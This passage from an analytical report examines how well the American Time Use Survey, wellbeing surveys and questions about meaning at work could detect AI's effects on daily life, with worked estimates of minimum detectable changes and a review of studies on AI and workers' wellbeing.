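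The survey's question about who was present does not detect AI use either. BLS's *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026) lists the possible answers, which range from a spouse or a parent to co-workers and customers. There is no code for an AI, so an hour with a chatbot and nobody else in the room is recorded as time alone. That is accurate, and researchers who study isolation may prefer it. But if a widower spends one evening confiding in a chatbot and the next browsing the internet, the two evenings could get the same activity code and the same company code.

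Time diaries mostly miss AI use that accompanies another activity. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe while cooking is recorded as cooking, and someone who talks to an AI assistant on the drive home is recorded as travelling, because the coding rules always treat travel as the main activity. Most tasks at work share a single code. If Suh and Oh are right that Korean workers took most of the time AI saved them as leisure on the job, an American diary would miss such leisure unless workers mentioned taking breaks.

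Time-diary surveys may not include the people who use AI. A father who stops helping his 14-year-old daughter with homework would report less time on childcare, but she would be too young to be surveyed about what she did instead.

The ATUS is a valid measure of whether people's time has shifted between broad activities, but a poor measure of how much they use AI or what they use it for. Browsing records are better suited to measuring AI use. An early warning might need only to track shifts in people's time, provided the shifts are large enough to detect.

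### How small a change the ATUS can detect

Household management, the category that covers most family paperwork, is a good test of what time diaries can detect. Americans spent an average of 0.17 hours (about ten minutes) a day on it in 2025. That average is low because most people did none on a given day. The 18.6% who did some spent an average of 0.92 hours (about 55 minutes) on it.

All those zeros make the answers vary a great deal. If p is the share of people who did the activity, m is their average time and d is the standard deviation of their times, the standard deviation s across everyone is given by:

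s² = p × (m² + d²) − (p × m)²

BLS's release gives p and m but not d. Suppose d equals m, which is plausible when a few people spend whole afternoons on their finances and many spend a few minutes. Then s is 0.53 hours, or 32 minutes, which is three times the average. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. With a sample of that size in each of two years, the formula for the minimum detectable change gives:

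2.8 × 32 × √(1/6,100 + 1/6,100) ≈ 1.6 minutes a day

That is about 16% of the time Americans spend on household management. The result depends little on the guess about d. Even if everyone who did any household management spent exactly 55 minutes on it, the minimum detectable change would still be 1.1 minutes, or 11%, because the survey covers only one day per person and most people do no household management on that day.

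AI would have to spread widely to cause a 16% fall in time spent on household management. If a third of the people who do it halved their time, the national average would drop by about 17%, just enough to detect. If a fifth did, the average would drop by 10%, and the chance of finding a statistically significant fall would be only about 42%. To detect a 5% fall reliably, BLS would need about 61,000 interviews a year, ten times as many as it does now.

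These figures are optimistic because they give every diary equal weight. Weekends make up half of the diaries but only two-sevenths of the week, so BLS has to give weekday diaries more weight. For household management, which takes the same average time on weekdays and weekends, that adjustment alone raises the minimum detectable change from 1.6 to about 1.8 minutes. BLS also adjusts for groups who are less likely to respond, which increases the error further. Using BLS's usual 90% confidence level, instead of the 95% used here, would lower the 1.6 minutes to about 1.4 but double the rate of false alarms.

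Focusing on the people most affected helps only with large changes. Suppose that the workers most exposed to AI make up a tenth of respondents, or 610 people a year. If they halved the time they spend on household management, they would each save about 5.1 minutes a day, which is also the minimum detectable change for a group of that size. A comparison limited to these workers would therefore usually detect a halving, but could not reliably detect anything smaller. The same halving would lower the national average by only half a minute, which would almost certainly go undetected.

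Researchers can also combine several years of diaries. Comparing two years with the previous two lowers the minimum detectable change to about 1.2 minutes. Pooling years is the usual practice for small groups and works well for studying slow trends, but it delays an early warning. Even without pooling, BLS published the 2025 averages on 25 June 2026, nearly 18 months after the year began.

### A shrinking sample

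The ATUS used to be able to detect smaller changes because its sample was larger. BLS interviewed about 20,700 people in 2003, the survey's first year, and a sample that large could detect a change in household management time as small as about 0.9 minutes. From 2003 to 2024, BLS averaged about 11,500 interviews a year, almost twice the 2025 figure.

BLS cut the sample after the first year, and the share of selected people who completed an interview fell from about 58% in 2003 to under 40% in 2021. BLS warns that a low response rate can cause errors if people who refuse spend their days differently from those who take part. This could affect estimates of AI use, because people who ignore calls from unknown numbers may well use chatbots more than people who will talk to a stranger for 15 minutes or more, although nobody has yet shown this.

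Woods and Denton report that BLS is exploring an online version to improve response, but has not scheduled it. They also rule out a larger sample for budgetary reasons. Answering online might suit people who now refuse, but it might also change what people report, since no interviewer would ask what they were using the computer for. If the online version arrived while AI was spreading quickly, analysts would have to work out whether the new format or AI had changed the figures. BLS has promised extensive testing before making any changes.

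The 2025 figures also lack diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because BLS suspended interviews from 1 October to 12 November during the federal government shutdown. At the rate of the rest of the year, those 43 days would have produced about 800 more interviews. BLS weighted the diaries from 12 November to 30 December to represent the whole quarter, so seven weeks that include Thanksgiving and Christmas stand in for three months. BLS data have usually shown little seasonal variation, but BLS acknowledges that it cannot measure the effect of the gap. Federal employees sent home without pay, for example, may have spent October very differently from December.

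The shutdown was the second such interruption in six years. BLS also suspended interviews early in the pandemic and changed its weighting method for 2020 as a result (BLS, 2026). A survey meant to warn of sudden social change should ideally continue through such disruptions.

### The fall in socialising

Time diaries detect large changes. One of the largest in recent years is a fall in socialising, which people worry AI will damage. The share of Americans who socialised on an average day fell from 38% in 2015 to 30% in 2025, and the average time fell from 41 minutes a day to 35. The ATUS defines socialising as talking to people face to face or going to or hosting social events. Over the same decade, time spent playing games or using a computer for leisure rose from 25 minutes a day to 37.

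Seven of the ten years had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so looking only at the two endpoints could mislead someone into blaming AI companions. Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home* (2025) reported that the share was already 30% in 2024, so it did not visibly fall in the following year, when chatbot use was growing fast.

The longer record shows the same trend. Rinderknecht and colleagues combined the ATUS with older American diaries and found that the leisure time working-age adults spent alone rose from 58 minutes a day in 1965 to 119 in 2018. The chance of spending five hours or more that way in a day rose nearly sixfold. Fewer marriages and more people living alone explained part of the growth, but most remained unexplained. Other researchers have found that time alone also rose in Canada, Norway and Finland, again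 before chatbots existed.

Solitary leisure was already rising by a little over a minute a year, for reasons nobody fully understands, so AI's effect would have to show up as a departure from that trend. If the standard deviation of reported times is about equal to their average, the ATUS could not reliably detect a one-year rise of less than six minutes, which is about five years of growth at the old pace. Even if chatbots doubled that pace, the diaries would not show it for several years.

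The share of people who socialise is a little easier to track, because it depends only on whether they did so at all. With 6,100 people a year, the smallest detectable change is about 2.3 percentage points. The share fell by an average of 0.8 points a year between 2015 and 2025, and analysts would need about three years to detect a decline at that pace. That is quick enough for some policymakers, but it leaves little lead time before an election.

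Less socialising does not necessarily mean that people are worse off. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) counts video calls and texting as telephone calls, separately from socialising, so a woman who starts calling her sister every day instead of visiting once a week would socialise less by this measure. If a lonely man replaced three hours of television with three hours of talking to an AI companion, the socialising figure would not change, and we couldn't tell from his diary whether he was better or worse off.

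### The AI questions proposed for 2027

As a partial remedy, BLS (2026) proposed adding questions about AI to the ATUS. Its notice appeared on 10 July 2026 in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and invited comments until 8 September. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the main passage. BLS wants to find out whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, and how this varies with occupation and other characteristics. It also wants to see how AI use relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure. The questions would run for two years from January 2027.

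At the time of the notice, no federal survey linked people's use of AI to a detailed record of their day. Collecting both in the same interview would let researchers compare the diaries of people who do and don't use AI. If a third of respondents use AI, two years of data at the 2025 sample size would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 1.7 minutes a day in household management between the two groups, before allowing for the survey weights.

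A difference in paperwork time between people who use AI for it and people who don't would not show that AI had saved anyone time. People may use AI for paperwork because they have a lot of it, so they could spend longer on it than non-users even if AI had halved the time it took them. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) interviews each person only once, so it can't track how people's time use changes as they take up AI.

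The new questions may be most useful when combined with the old diaries. At present, researchers have to guess which groups AI affects by using exposure indices. If the 2027 interviews show that, say, bookkeepers use AI at home far more than nurses do, researchers could use diaries from before 2022 to check whether the two groups' days have since diverged. The ATUS has asked about occupations from the start, so that baseline already exists.

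How much the questions add to the diary depends on how BLS attaches them. If interviewers ask about AI for each entry, researchers could see when people use it and for which activities. If interviewers ask only general questions after the diary, researchers might learn that a respondent uses AI for cooking, but not whether she used it for yesterday's dinner. The notice promises to show "when, how, and for which tasks" people use AI, which suggests the more detailed approach. But Woods and Denton write that modules, BLS's term for temporary sets of questions, usually come at the end of the interview. Either way, people may not report AI that they don't notice, such as the summary above search results.

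None of the proposal's four aims concerns whether people welcome the change in how they spend their time. Its questions also cover only the respondent's own use of AI, but much of the harm people fear comes from other people's use. A translator who loses clients to software she refuses to use would count as a non-user. Her diary might show fewer hours of work and more of job hunting, but her answers to the AI questions would not show why.

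The questions may not go ahead on schedule. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that BLS was still seeking clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that must approve new federal surveys. If interviews begin in January 2027 and BLS keeps to its usual timetable, the first year's results would appear in mid-2028, a few months before the November presidential election, and the second year's in mid-2029.

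After that the questions would end, unless somebody paid to continue them. Woods and Denton explain that sponsors pay for modules, and that BLS can't afford to run them regularly on its own. A module on paid leave and flexible work ran in 2017–18 and did not return until 2024–25. A similar gap in the AI questions would leave researchers with data from two early years and no way to tell how quickly things had changed since.

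## What can wellbeing surveys detect?

Most time diaries show how people spend their days, but not whether they are happier for it. Wellbeing surveys ask them directly. Some economists distrust the answers because nobody can check whether one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's, but there is fairly good evidence that the answers mean something. A bigger obstacle to detecting AI's effects is that harm to a small group barely moves a national average.

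### Three kinds of question

Official surveys in the UK use four wellbeing questions, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The Government Statistical Service's *Personal wellbeing harmonised standard* sets out the wording. One question asks for a life evaluation: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Another asks to what extent people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The other two measure affect by asking how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday. ONS first put these questions in its Annual Population Survey in April 2011, so the UK has more than eleven years of answers from before ChatGPT.

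The polling company Gallup, which surveys most of the world's countries, measures life evaluation differently. It asks people to imagine a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. AI could affect answers to this question without changing anyone's life. A woman who came to believe that AI made a much better life possible might place herself on a lower step than before. Her answer to the British question, which doesn't mention a best possible life, might stay the same.

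The three kinds of answer can also diverge. The father who leaves his daughter's homework to a chatbot may have calmer evenings and give a higher score for how happy he felt yesterday, but find what he does a little less worthwhile and rate his life as a whole the same as before. A government that tracked only life satisfaction would miss both changes. The worthwhile question covers everything a person does, so a survey may miss a loss of meaning at work unless it asks about the job separately.

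The order of the questions matters too. The Government Statistical Service recommends asking about wellbeing straight after the basic demographic questions, so that the survey's main topic does not influence the answers. Angus Deaton's *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012) shows how large this influence can be. When Gallup's interviewers asked about politics first, Americans' life evaluations dropped by far more than they had at the worst of the 2008–09 crisis. If a statistical office began asking about AI and jobs just before the life satisfaction question, the new order could lower reported life satisfaction, and the office could wrongly attribute the fall to AI.

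### Feelings tied to activities

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004). It shows which parts of a day felt good or bad, which a question about the whole day can't do. People divide the previous day into episodes, and for each one they write down what they were doing and who was with them, then rate how they felt.

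Kahneman and colleagues surveyed 909 employed women in Texas, who reported enjoying looking after their children less than cooking or watching television. Few parents would conclude that childcare is worth less than television. If AI took over some of the tiring parts of care, a measure of enjoyment alone would probably show an improvement, even if parents felt they had lost something.

The ATUS Well-Being Module applies a similar idea to a national sample. According to BLS's *Well-being Module Requirements* (2021), a computer picks three activities at random from each completed diary, and the interviewer asks seven questions about each. Six ask how happy, sad, tired and stressed the person was, how much pain they felt, and how meaningful the activity seemed. The seventh asks whether the person was interacting with anyone, and someone who had been talking to a chatbot could reasonably answer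 yes or no.

BLS's *ATUS Modules* lists rounds of the well-being module in 2010, 2012, 2013 and March to December 2021, and none since. These rounds all predate ChatGPT and would make a good baseline. If BLS ran the module again in 2027 and 2028, alongside its proposed questions on AI, researchers could see whether people who use AI for a task feel differently about it from people who don't.

Even then, the module could detect only large changes in how people feel about a particular task. In 2025 about 1,100 ATUS respondents did some household management on their diary day. If a typical diary contains fifteen activities that the computer could pick, and one of them is household management, the computer would pick it for a fifth of these people, or about 230. If the standard deviation of ratings on the module's 0-to-6 scale is 1.6 points, the smallest change the module could detect from one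 year to the next is about 0.4 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Whether the answers are reliable

Researchers can test how reliable wellbeing surveys are by asking the same people twice. For *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (2008), Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlations between the two sets of answers were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is lower than for questions about education or income, partly because moods change in two weeks. Random error largely cancels out in a large sample, although it makes small changes harder to detect.

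Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, benefit from the stable part of people's answers. If r is the correlation between someone's answers in two successive interviews and n is the number of people, the formula becomes:

minimum detectable change ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

When r is 0.5, a panel needs half as many interviews as two fresh samples to detect the same change, and a quarter as many people, because each person is interviewed twice. A panel also shows whether the average fell because the same people felt worse or because different people answered.

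Reliable answers could still be meaningless, so researchers have also checked whether they predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations. The data cover 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia (INET Oxford, *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour*). Kaiser and Oswald found that people who gave lower ratings were more likely to later leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, or to visit a hospital. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point fall predicted about the same increase in these outcomes at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

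This is impressive for a question that takes a few seconds to answer, and it suggests that a fall in satisfaction among translators, for example, could be followed by many of them leaving the occupation. But these actions are private, and someone who quits a job they dislike may be less likely to organise against AI than someone who can't afford to quit. Kaiser also cautions that the results may not hold in poorer countries.

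### The dispute over happiness scales

Comparing averages requires stronger assumptions than predicting behaviour does. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that each step on the scale must stand for the same change in feeling, and that each number must mean the same thing to different people and at different times. People may not answer this way, because feelings have no natural upper limit but the scale stops at 10.

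Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that a conclusion can reverse if the steps on a survey's scale represent unequal amounts of wellbeing. Suppose ten clerks all rate their lives at 6. After their firm adopts AI, five fall to 4 and five rise to 9, so the average rises from 6 to 6.5. But if each step below 6 represents twice as much wellbeing as each step above it, the first five have each lost four units and the others have each gained only three, so the clerks are worse off on average. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research with adjustments of this sort, which they considered plausible.

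Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik defend the scales in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), arguing that many reversals require very uneven steps. The straight-line relationship between people's answers and their later behaviour is also some evidence that the steps are fairly even. It isn't conclusive, because researchers can't observe feelings directly. The relationship would still be a straight line if people's answers and their decisions to leave both depended on their feelings in the same uneven way.

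The objection to averages doesn't apply when everyone moves in the same direction. If five clerks had fallen to 4 and the rest had stayed at 6, changing the spacing between points on the scale could not turn this into an improvement. But AI will probably help some people and hurt others in the same office, which is when the average is least trustworthy. Reporting the share of people who rate their lives at 4 or below avoids the assumption of equal steps, though a 4 must still mean the same thing from year to year.

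People's ability to adapt raises doubts about what wellbeing surveys can detect. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Andrew Clark and colleagues used twenty years of panel data to follow Germans through major life events. Satisfaction fell after bereavement or divorce, but the data were consistent with a full recovery within several years. Men who became unemployed showed little sign of adapting. The recoveries may mean that people came to feel better, or that they lowered their standards and now give a 7 to a life they would once have rated 5.

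These explanations have very different implications for welfare. If workers rate their lives as highly as before because they no longer expect interesting work, most people would say they have lost something. The distinction may matter less for predicting backlash, because people who have lowered their expectations may also be less angry.

Clark and colleagues also found that satisfaction often started to fall before the event. A survey might therefore detect some of the harm from AI-related job losses before the jobs disappear, at least among workers who expect to lose theirs.

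### How a national average hides concentrated harm

Suppose AI lowers life satisfaction by 0.7 points for 5% of adults and has no effect on anyone else. The national average falls by 0.035 points (5% of 0.7). With a standard deviation of 2 points and 10,000 people in each of two yearly samples, the smallest change the survey can reliably detect is about 0.08 points, more than twice the actual fall. Detecting a fall of 0.035 points that reliably would take about 51,000 interviews a year.

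If the office knew who was affected, it could detect the same harm with about 130 affected people in each sample. In practice, it might know only that they all belong to the quarter of the population most exposed to AI. The table compares these three situations.

| Group compared | People in each sample | Average fall | Minimum detectable change | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
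| All adults | 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.08 | 23% |
| The most exposed quarter | 2,500 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 70% |
| Only those harmed | 500 | 0.70 | 0.35 | Over 99% |

An exposure index therefore recovers much of the lost sensitivity, even though four in five of the people it picks out are unharmed. This assumes that it picks out everyone who is harmed and that the other exposed workers don't benefit. If each of those other workers gained 0.175 points, neither the group's average nor the country's would change.

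The severity of the harm matters as well as the total. Suppose instead that 1% of adults lose 3.5 points each, so someone who would have answered 7 now answers 3 or 4. The national average again falls by 0.035, which would probably go unnoticed. But if 5% of adults normally answer 4 or below, that share would rise to almost 6%, which two samples of 10,000 could just detect. Statistical offices that publish only averages would miss these severe losses, which people are least likely to put up with.

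Real surveys are often less sensitive than these figures suggest. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 6,238 employed adults from a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey. Average life satisfaction was 6.9, with a standard error of about 0.1, whereas the simple formula gives 0.025 if the standard deviation is 2.

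Uneven response rates explain at least part of the difference. People with no more than a high-school education made up 12% of those interviewed but 34% of the workers they represented, so each of their answers had to count almost three times. Comparing two surveys of this kind would usually reveal only changes of at least about 0.4 points, more than ten times the fall in the example.

### What studies of AI and workers' wellbeing have found

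Several research teams have avoided the problem of national averages by comparing workers who have more contact with AI with those who have less. The best-known study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (2025) by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, used the German Socio-Economic Panel to compare changes in wellbeing over time between people in more and less exposed occupations. The data covered two decades, ending in 2020, according to The Debrief's *The worst case scenarios are not inevitable* (2025).

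Giuntella and colleagues' results depended on how they measured contact with AI. According to the summary in *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (Khan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), exposure through a person's occupation had no sizeable negative effect on wellbeing or mental health, but workers who said they used AI tools reported somewhat lower life and job satisfaction. Giuntella and colleagues also found that exposed workers' health improved, possibly because their jobs became less physically demanding.

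Duran-Vanegas and Tuda (2025), in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being*, applied the same approach to an Australian panel that began in 2001. They counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median on an index linking its tasks to progress in AI. They compared how the answers of exposed workers and other workers changed after 2016, adjusting for each person's usual level of satisfaction.

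After 2016, exposed workers' satisfaction with their hours fell by 0.06 standard deviations relative to other workers, and their satisfaction with job security fell by 0.03. They also reported more freedom to decide how to do their work. There was no clear change in their health. The abstract reports that overall job satisfaction fell, but the conclusion reports no significant effect, and the main estimates fit the conclusion.

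The Australian results also change with the sample. When Duran-Vanegas and Tuda classified people by their occupation before 2010, to allow for workers changing jobs in response to AI, overall job satisfaction and mental health both fell. With 22 outcomes in the main analysis, about one would look significant by chance. The hours exposed workers wanted to work also began to fall around 2012, four years before the study assumes AI arrived. Something other than AI may therefore explain part of the pattern.

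*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) examined a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees, about 9% of whom used AI in their work. Users were more satisfied with their jobs than people in workplaces without AI, but most of that gap disappeared after adjustment for differences in occupation, education and health. Users were still more engaged in their work, meaning more enthusiastic and energetic about it.

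In the American survey, people who used AI for more tasks at work reported higher life satisfaction but were also more likely to feel lonely. Each additional standard deviation in the number of tasks went with 0.11 standard deviations higher life satisfaction and a 13% higher prevalence of loneliness. Bather and colleagues found no clear link with psychological distress. In the European Union, Khan and colleagues found slightly lower wellbeing where workers had more contact with AI, by 0.073 standard deviations for each standard deviation of contact. Their data came from 8,065 employees in April and May 2024.

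### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as AI. Khan and colleagues measured how often algorithms carried out management tasks in a person's workplace, such as monitoring staff. Bather and colleagues counted the tasks for which people used AI themselves. There is little reason to expect the same effect on wellbeing for a warehouse worker whose shifts are allocated by an algorithm as for a consultant who drafts reports with a chatbot.

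People who use AI also differ from those who don't. In the American survey, 42% of users lived in households with incomes of at least $150,000, against 17% of non-users, and users were more likely to be married. Bather and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for everything that might make someone both satisfied with life and keen on new tools. They also surveyed each person only once, so they can't rule out that satisfied workers were readier to take up AI.

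Surveys can also miss small effects. The Finnish estimate for job satisfaction among AI users has a standard error of 0.045 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which implies a minimum detectable difference of about 0.13 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. That is two and a half times the largest fall in satisfaction in Australia. Bryson and colleagues say their sample may have been too small, and suggest that Finland's generous safety net may have protected workers from the harms. Their data can't show whether workers were protected or the study missed an effect.

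Most of these studies also leave out the people who may have suffered most, because the Finnish, American and EU samples include only people in work. A translator who lost all her clients to AI in 2025 would not be in the American sample, and the satisfaction of the translators who remained could even push the average up. Duran-Vanegas and Tuda kept unemployed people in their sample, classified by their last occupation. Unemployed people can't report job satisfaction, so life satisfaction is the better measure here.

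Timing may matter most. The German data end in 2020 and the Australian data in 2022, so we can learn little about chatbots from either panel. The German workers who reported using AI tools probably meant specialised systems their employers had chosen. By March 2026, 52% of American workers used AI, often for searching or writing. The newer surveys cover this period but can't follow the same people through it, as the next rounds of the panels could.

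Asking workers how AI has affected them avoids the need for a comparison group but introduces other problems. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) uses OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries in early 2022. Of those whose employers had adopted AI, 52% said it had improved mental health at work and 59% said the same of enjoyment of the job. After adjusting for differences between the groups, AI users were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to report greater enjoyment.

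However, interviewers asked users about their own mental health and enjoyment, but asked non-users about workers in their company. Nakavachara also grouped people who said AI had made things worse with those who saw no effect or didn't know, so the analysis can't show how many felt harmed. People may also credit AI with improvements that had other causes, or blame it for problems caused by a bad manager. Their answers are better evidence of workers' beliefs about AI than of its effects on them.

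Beliefs of this kind might help forecast political reactions, but the Finnish data give reason for caution. The share of employees who feared that technology would replace their work was 7.9% in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023, although AI advanced enormously in between. The interviews moved online during that time, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Workers who had this fear in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs over the following five years. Satisfaction predicted people's departures better in Kaiser and Oswald's data than this fear did in Finland, though the studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

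Randomised trials give clearer results because researchers decide who gets the AI and measure those people directly. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a review from October 2026, includes an American trial of AI that writes up notes during medical appointments. Although it had only 66 practitioners, the trial detected a 0.44-point fall in exhaustion and disengagement (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). But the practitioners still had their jobs and were using a tool designed to relieve them of paperwork. A trial like this can't show how medical typists felt when the same tool took over their work.

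## Can surveys detect a loss of meaning or identity at work?

The medical typists might keep their jobs after the new tool arrives and still feel that the work has lost its point. A survey about life in general could easily miss this. Psychologists and economists use more specific survey questions about meaning, identity and status. Whether these could detect a loss depends partly on how AI would cause it, and Gans's model of automation and meaning gives one precise account.

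### How a machine that nobody uses could make a job worse

As well as the wage, workers in the model value being useful and making a difference themselves. How much difference a worker makes depends on what Gans calls the perceived fallback, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post that summarises the paper. The fallback is the value that she believes would exist if she did not do the work. In simplified form:

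value of the job to her = wage + a × output + b × (output − fallback)

Here a is how much she cares about being useful, and b is how much she cares about making a difference herself.

Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator $60 for each drawing, which is worth $100 to the publisher. She believes that without her it would use a stock image worth $20, so she makes a difference of $80. If b is 0.1, that difference is worth $8 to her. Then a technology company publicly demonstrates an AI system that makes drawings worth $90. The difference she makes falls to $10, which is worth $1 to her. She has lost $7 a drawing, although her work is as good as before and the publisher has not bought the AI.

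Who bears the loss depends on her pay. If $60 was only just enough to keep her, the publisher now has to pay $67. If her contract pays $5 more than she needed to stay, she bears $5 of the loss and the publisher has to add only $2.

In the first case, the higher pay can make a machine worth using when it wasn't before. Suppose running the AI and checking its work costs $52 a drawing, and the publisher keeps $38. It kept $40 with the illustrator at her old rate, so it would have turned the AI down even for free. At her new rate of $67 a drawing, it keeps only $33 and would pay up to $5 to license the AI. The developer then gains at most $5 and the publisher loses $7, so together they are worse off. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable even when it lowers welfare.

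Gans's model assumes that people value their work by comparing it with what would have happened without them. Many workers already know that someone else could do their job. If a bus driver stayed home, another driver would take her route, so a self-driving bus would take little of this kind of satisfaction from her. If the model is right, the loss should be largest among people who thought they were hard to replace.

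Gans separates what a machine can do from how much workers think about it, and only the second affects how meaningful they find their work. An exaggerated demonstration would therefore do as much harm as an honest one if workers believed it.

The loss should appear when workers learn about a machine, possibly years before their employer buys one. Comparing AI users with non-users, as many studies of wellbeing do, would miss much of it because both groups have seen the same demonstrations. Surveys would also have to ask people what difference they make separately from how useful their work is, which the usual questions don't do.

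### What questions about meaning pick up

The simplest measure is a single question about job satisfaction, but the answer also reflects pay, hours and managers, and it can rise or fall with novelty. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which professionals with access to ChatGPT reported higher job satisfaction. The difference had disappeared two weeks later.

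The Work and Meaning Inventory, a standard psychology questionnaire, measures meaning more directly. People rate ten statements about whether their work feels meaningful, helps them understand themselves and the world, and serves a greater good. None of the statements is about pay, though mood could still affect the answers. The questionnaire is less suited to detecting Gans's mechanism, because our illustrator could agree that her work makes a positive difference to the world while believing that a machine would make nearly the same difference.

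Nikolova and colleagues distinguish between a job, which feels meaningful when it meets people's needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships, and a task, which feels meaningful when it seems significant or worthwhile in itself. A lawyer might find drafting contracts pointless after seeing an AI do it, but still find her job meaningful because of her clients. Asking her only about her job would miss the change, and asking only about drafting would make it seem more important than it is.

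### Identity and status

Occupational identity scales ask people how much they agree that, for example, criticism of their profession feels like a personal insult. A change in the score is hard to interpret because a translator whose occupation is in trouble might stop thinking of herself as a translator, which would lower her score, or become more defensive about her profession, which would raise it.

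Many polls ask only how important work is to a person's identity, which shows what people could lose but not whether they have begun to lose it. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 64% of American workers surveyed in October 2026 said paid work was extremely or very important to their personal identity, and 81% said the same about their role in their family. Earning money is probably a large part of that family role, so answers about identity may partly reflect pay.

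To measure status, researchers often show people a ladder with ten rungs and ask where they stand in society. The most widely used version describes the people at the top as those with the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs. Someone who keeps her salary and degree but loses professional respect has little reason to place herself much lower. The ladder also measures relative position. If AI reduced the prestige of most office jobs at once, many office workers might still place themselves on the same rung because the people around them had lost prestige too.

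Job insecurity can affect all these answers. A worker who expects to lose her job may enjoy it less, identify with it less and feel less respected, even if the work itself has not changed. To separate a loss of meaning from fear of unemployment, a survey would need questions about both.

### Which tasks people find meaningful

Surveys can be more specific by asking about individual tasks, because AI affects some parts of a job more than others. Ranjit and colleagues built their questionnaire from a review of 21 articles on meaningful work. Its 33 questions about each task include whether the task is pointless, whether it gives a sense of accomplishment, and whether the worker keeps doing it to look busy or valuable.

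They then compared 3,179 tasks that AI is likely to affect with 2,349 that it is less likely to affect, using an exposure index based on patents. Answers to seven of the 33 questions differed clearly between the two groups. The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower on four questions about emotions and contact with other people.

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that imitated workers for this comparison, gave ratings that differed from real workers' by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, roughly as much as the workers differed from one another. Ranjit and colleagues treated a gap of 0.1 points or more between the two groups of tasks as meaningful. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not. If GPT-4o tended to overrate how enjoyable creative computer work is, for example, that would skew the comparison. Using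 only the human ratings of 171 tasks, Ranjit and colleagues reproduced six of the seven differences, all except the one in creativity.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares whole occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs most at risk of automation tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, that relationship weakened or reversed, because language models can do parts of jobs such as teaching and therapy. The change came from the estimates of what machines can do, which also used different methods, so it does not show that teachers now find their work less meaningful.

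AI may also take over work that people are glad to lose. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) surveyed workers on how pointless they found particular tasks and whether they wanted AI to do them. Such questions could help identify where a high exposure score is good news.

Suh and Oh's Korean survey, carried out in May and June 2025, comes closest to measuring the net effect. Workers listed their main tasks, said how AI had changed the time each one took, and rated whether each task gave them personal fulfilment or a sense of achievement. Suh and Oh could use these answers to calculate whether AI had moved people's hours towards fulfilling work.

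The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Suh and Oh sensibly report the shift by occupation, since a national average would cancel out gains and losses. The result for each worker depends heavily on one task, because the task on which AI saved the most time accounted for about 70% of the total saving. Some of the affected tasks don't sound like drudgery. The reduction was largest for problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, and was 9.8% for developing educational materials.

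Satisfaction rose more with time saved than with output. On a scale from −5 to +5, a worker who saved 10% of her working time reported a change in satisfaction about 0.4 points higher than one who saved none. A 10% rise in output was associated with a difference of only 0.07 points. Few workers were clearly better off when Suh and Oh considered time and tasks together. Asking only about satisfaction would therefore give a favourable picture, largely because people like working less.

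Their measure of fulfilling work has a more basic limitation. Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a week planning lessons, which she finds fulfilling, and 20 hours marking, which she doesn't. AI halves the marking, and she spends the extra ten hours on planning. The fulfilling share of her work rises from 50% to 75%. But if she has also seen an AI write good lesson plans, planning may feel less fulfilling than it did. Suh and Oh asked for each rating only once, so they could not detect this change, which Gans's model predicts.

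### Experiments and repeated surveys

Nikolova and colleagues tested something close to Gans's idea. In early 2025 they asked representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge the same three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. A random half were told that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the rest were told that a marketing professional had written them. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task before and after judging the slogans, and could then suggest a slogan of their own.

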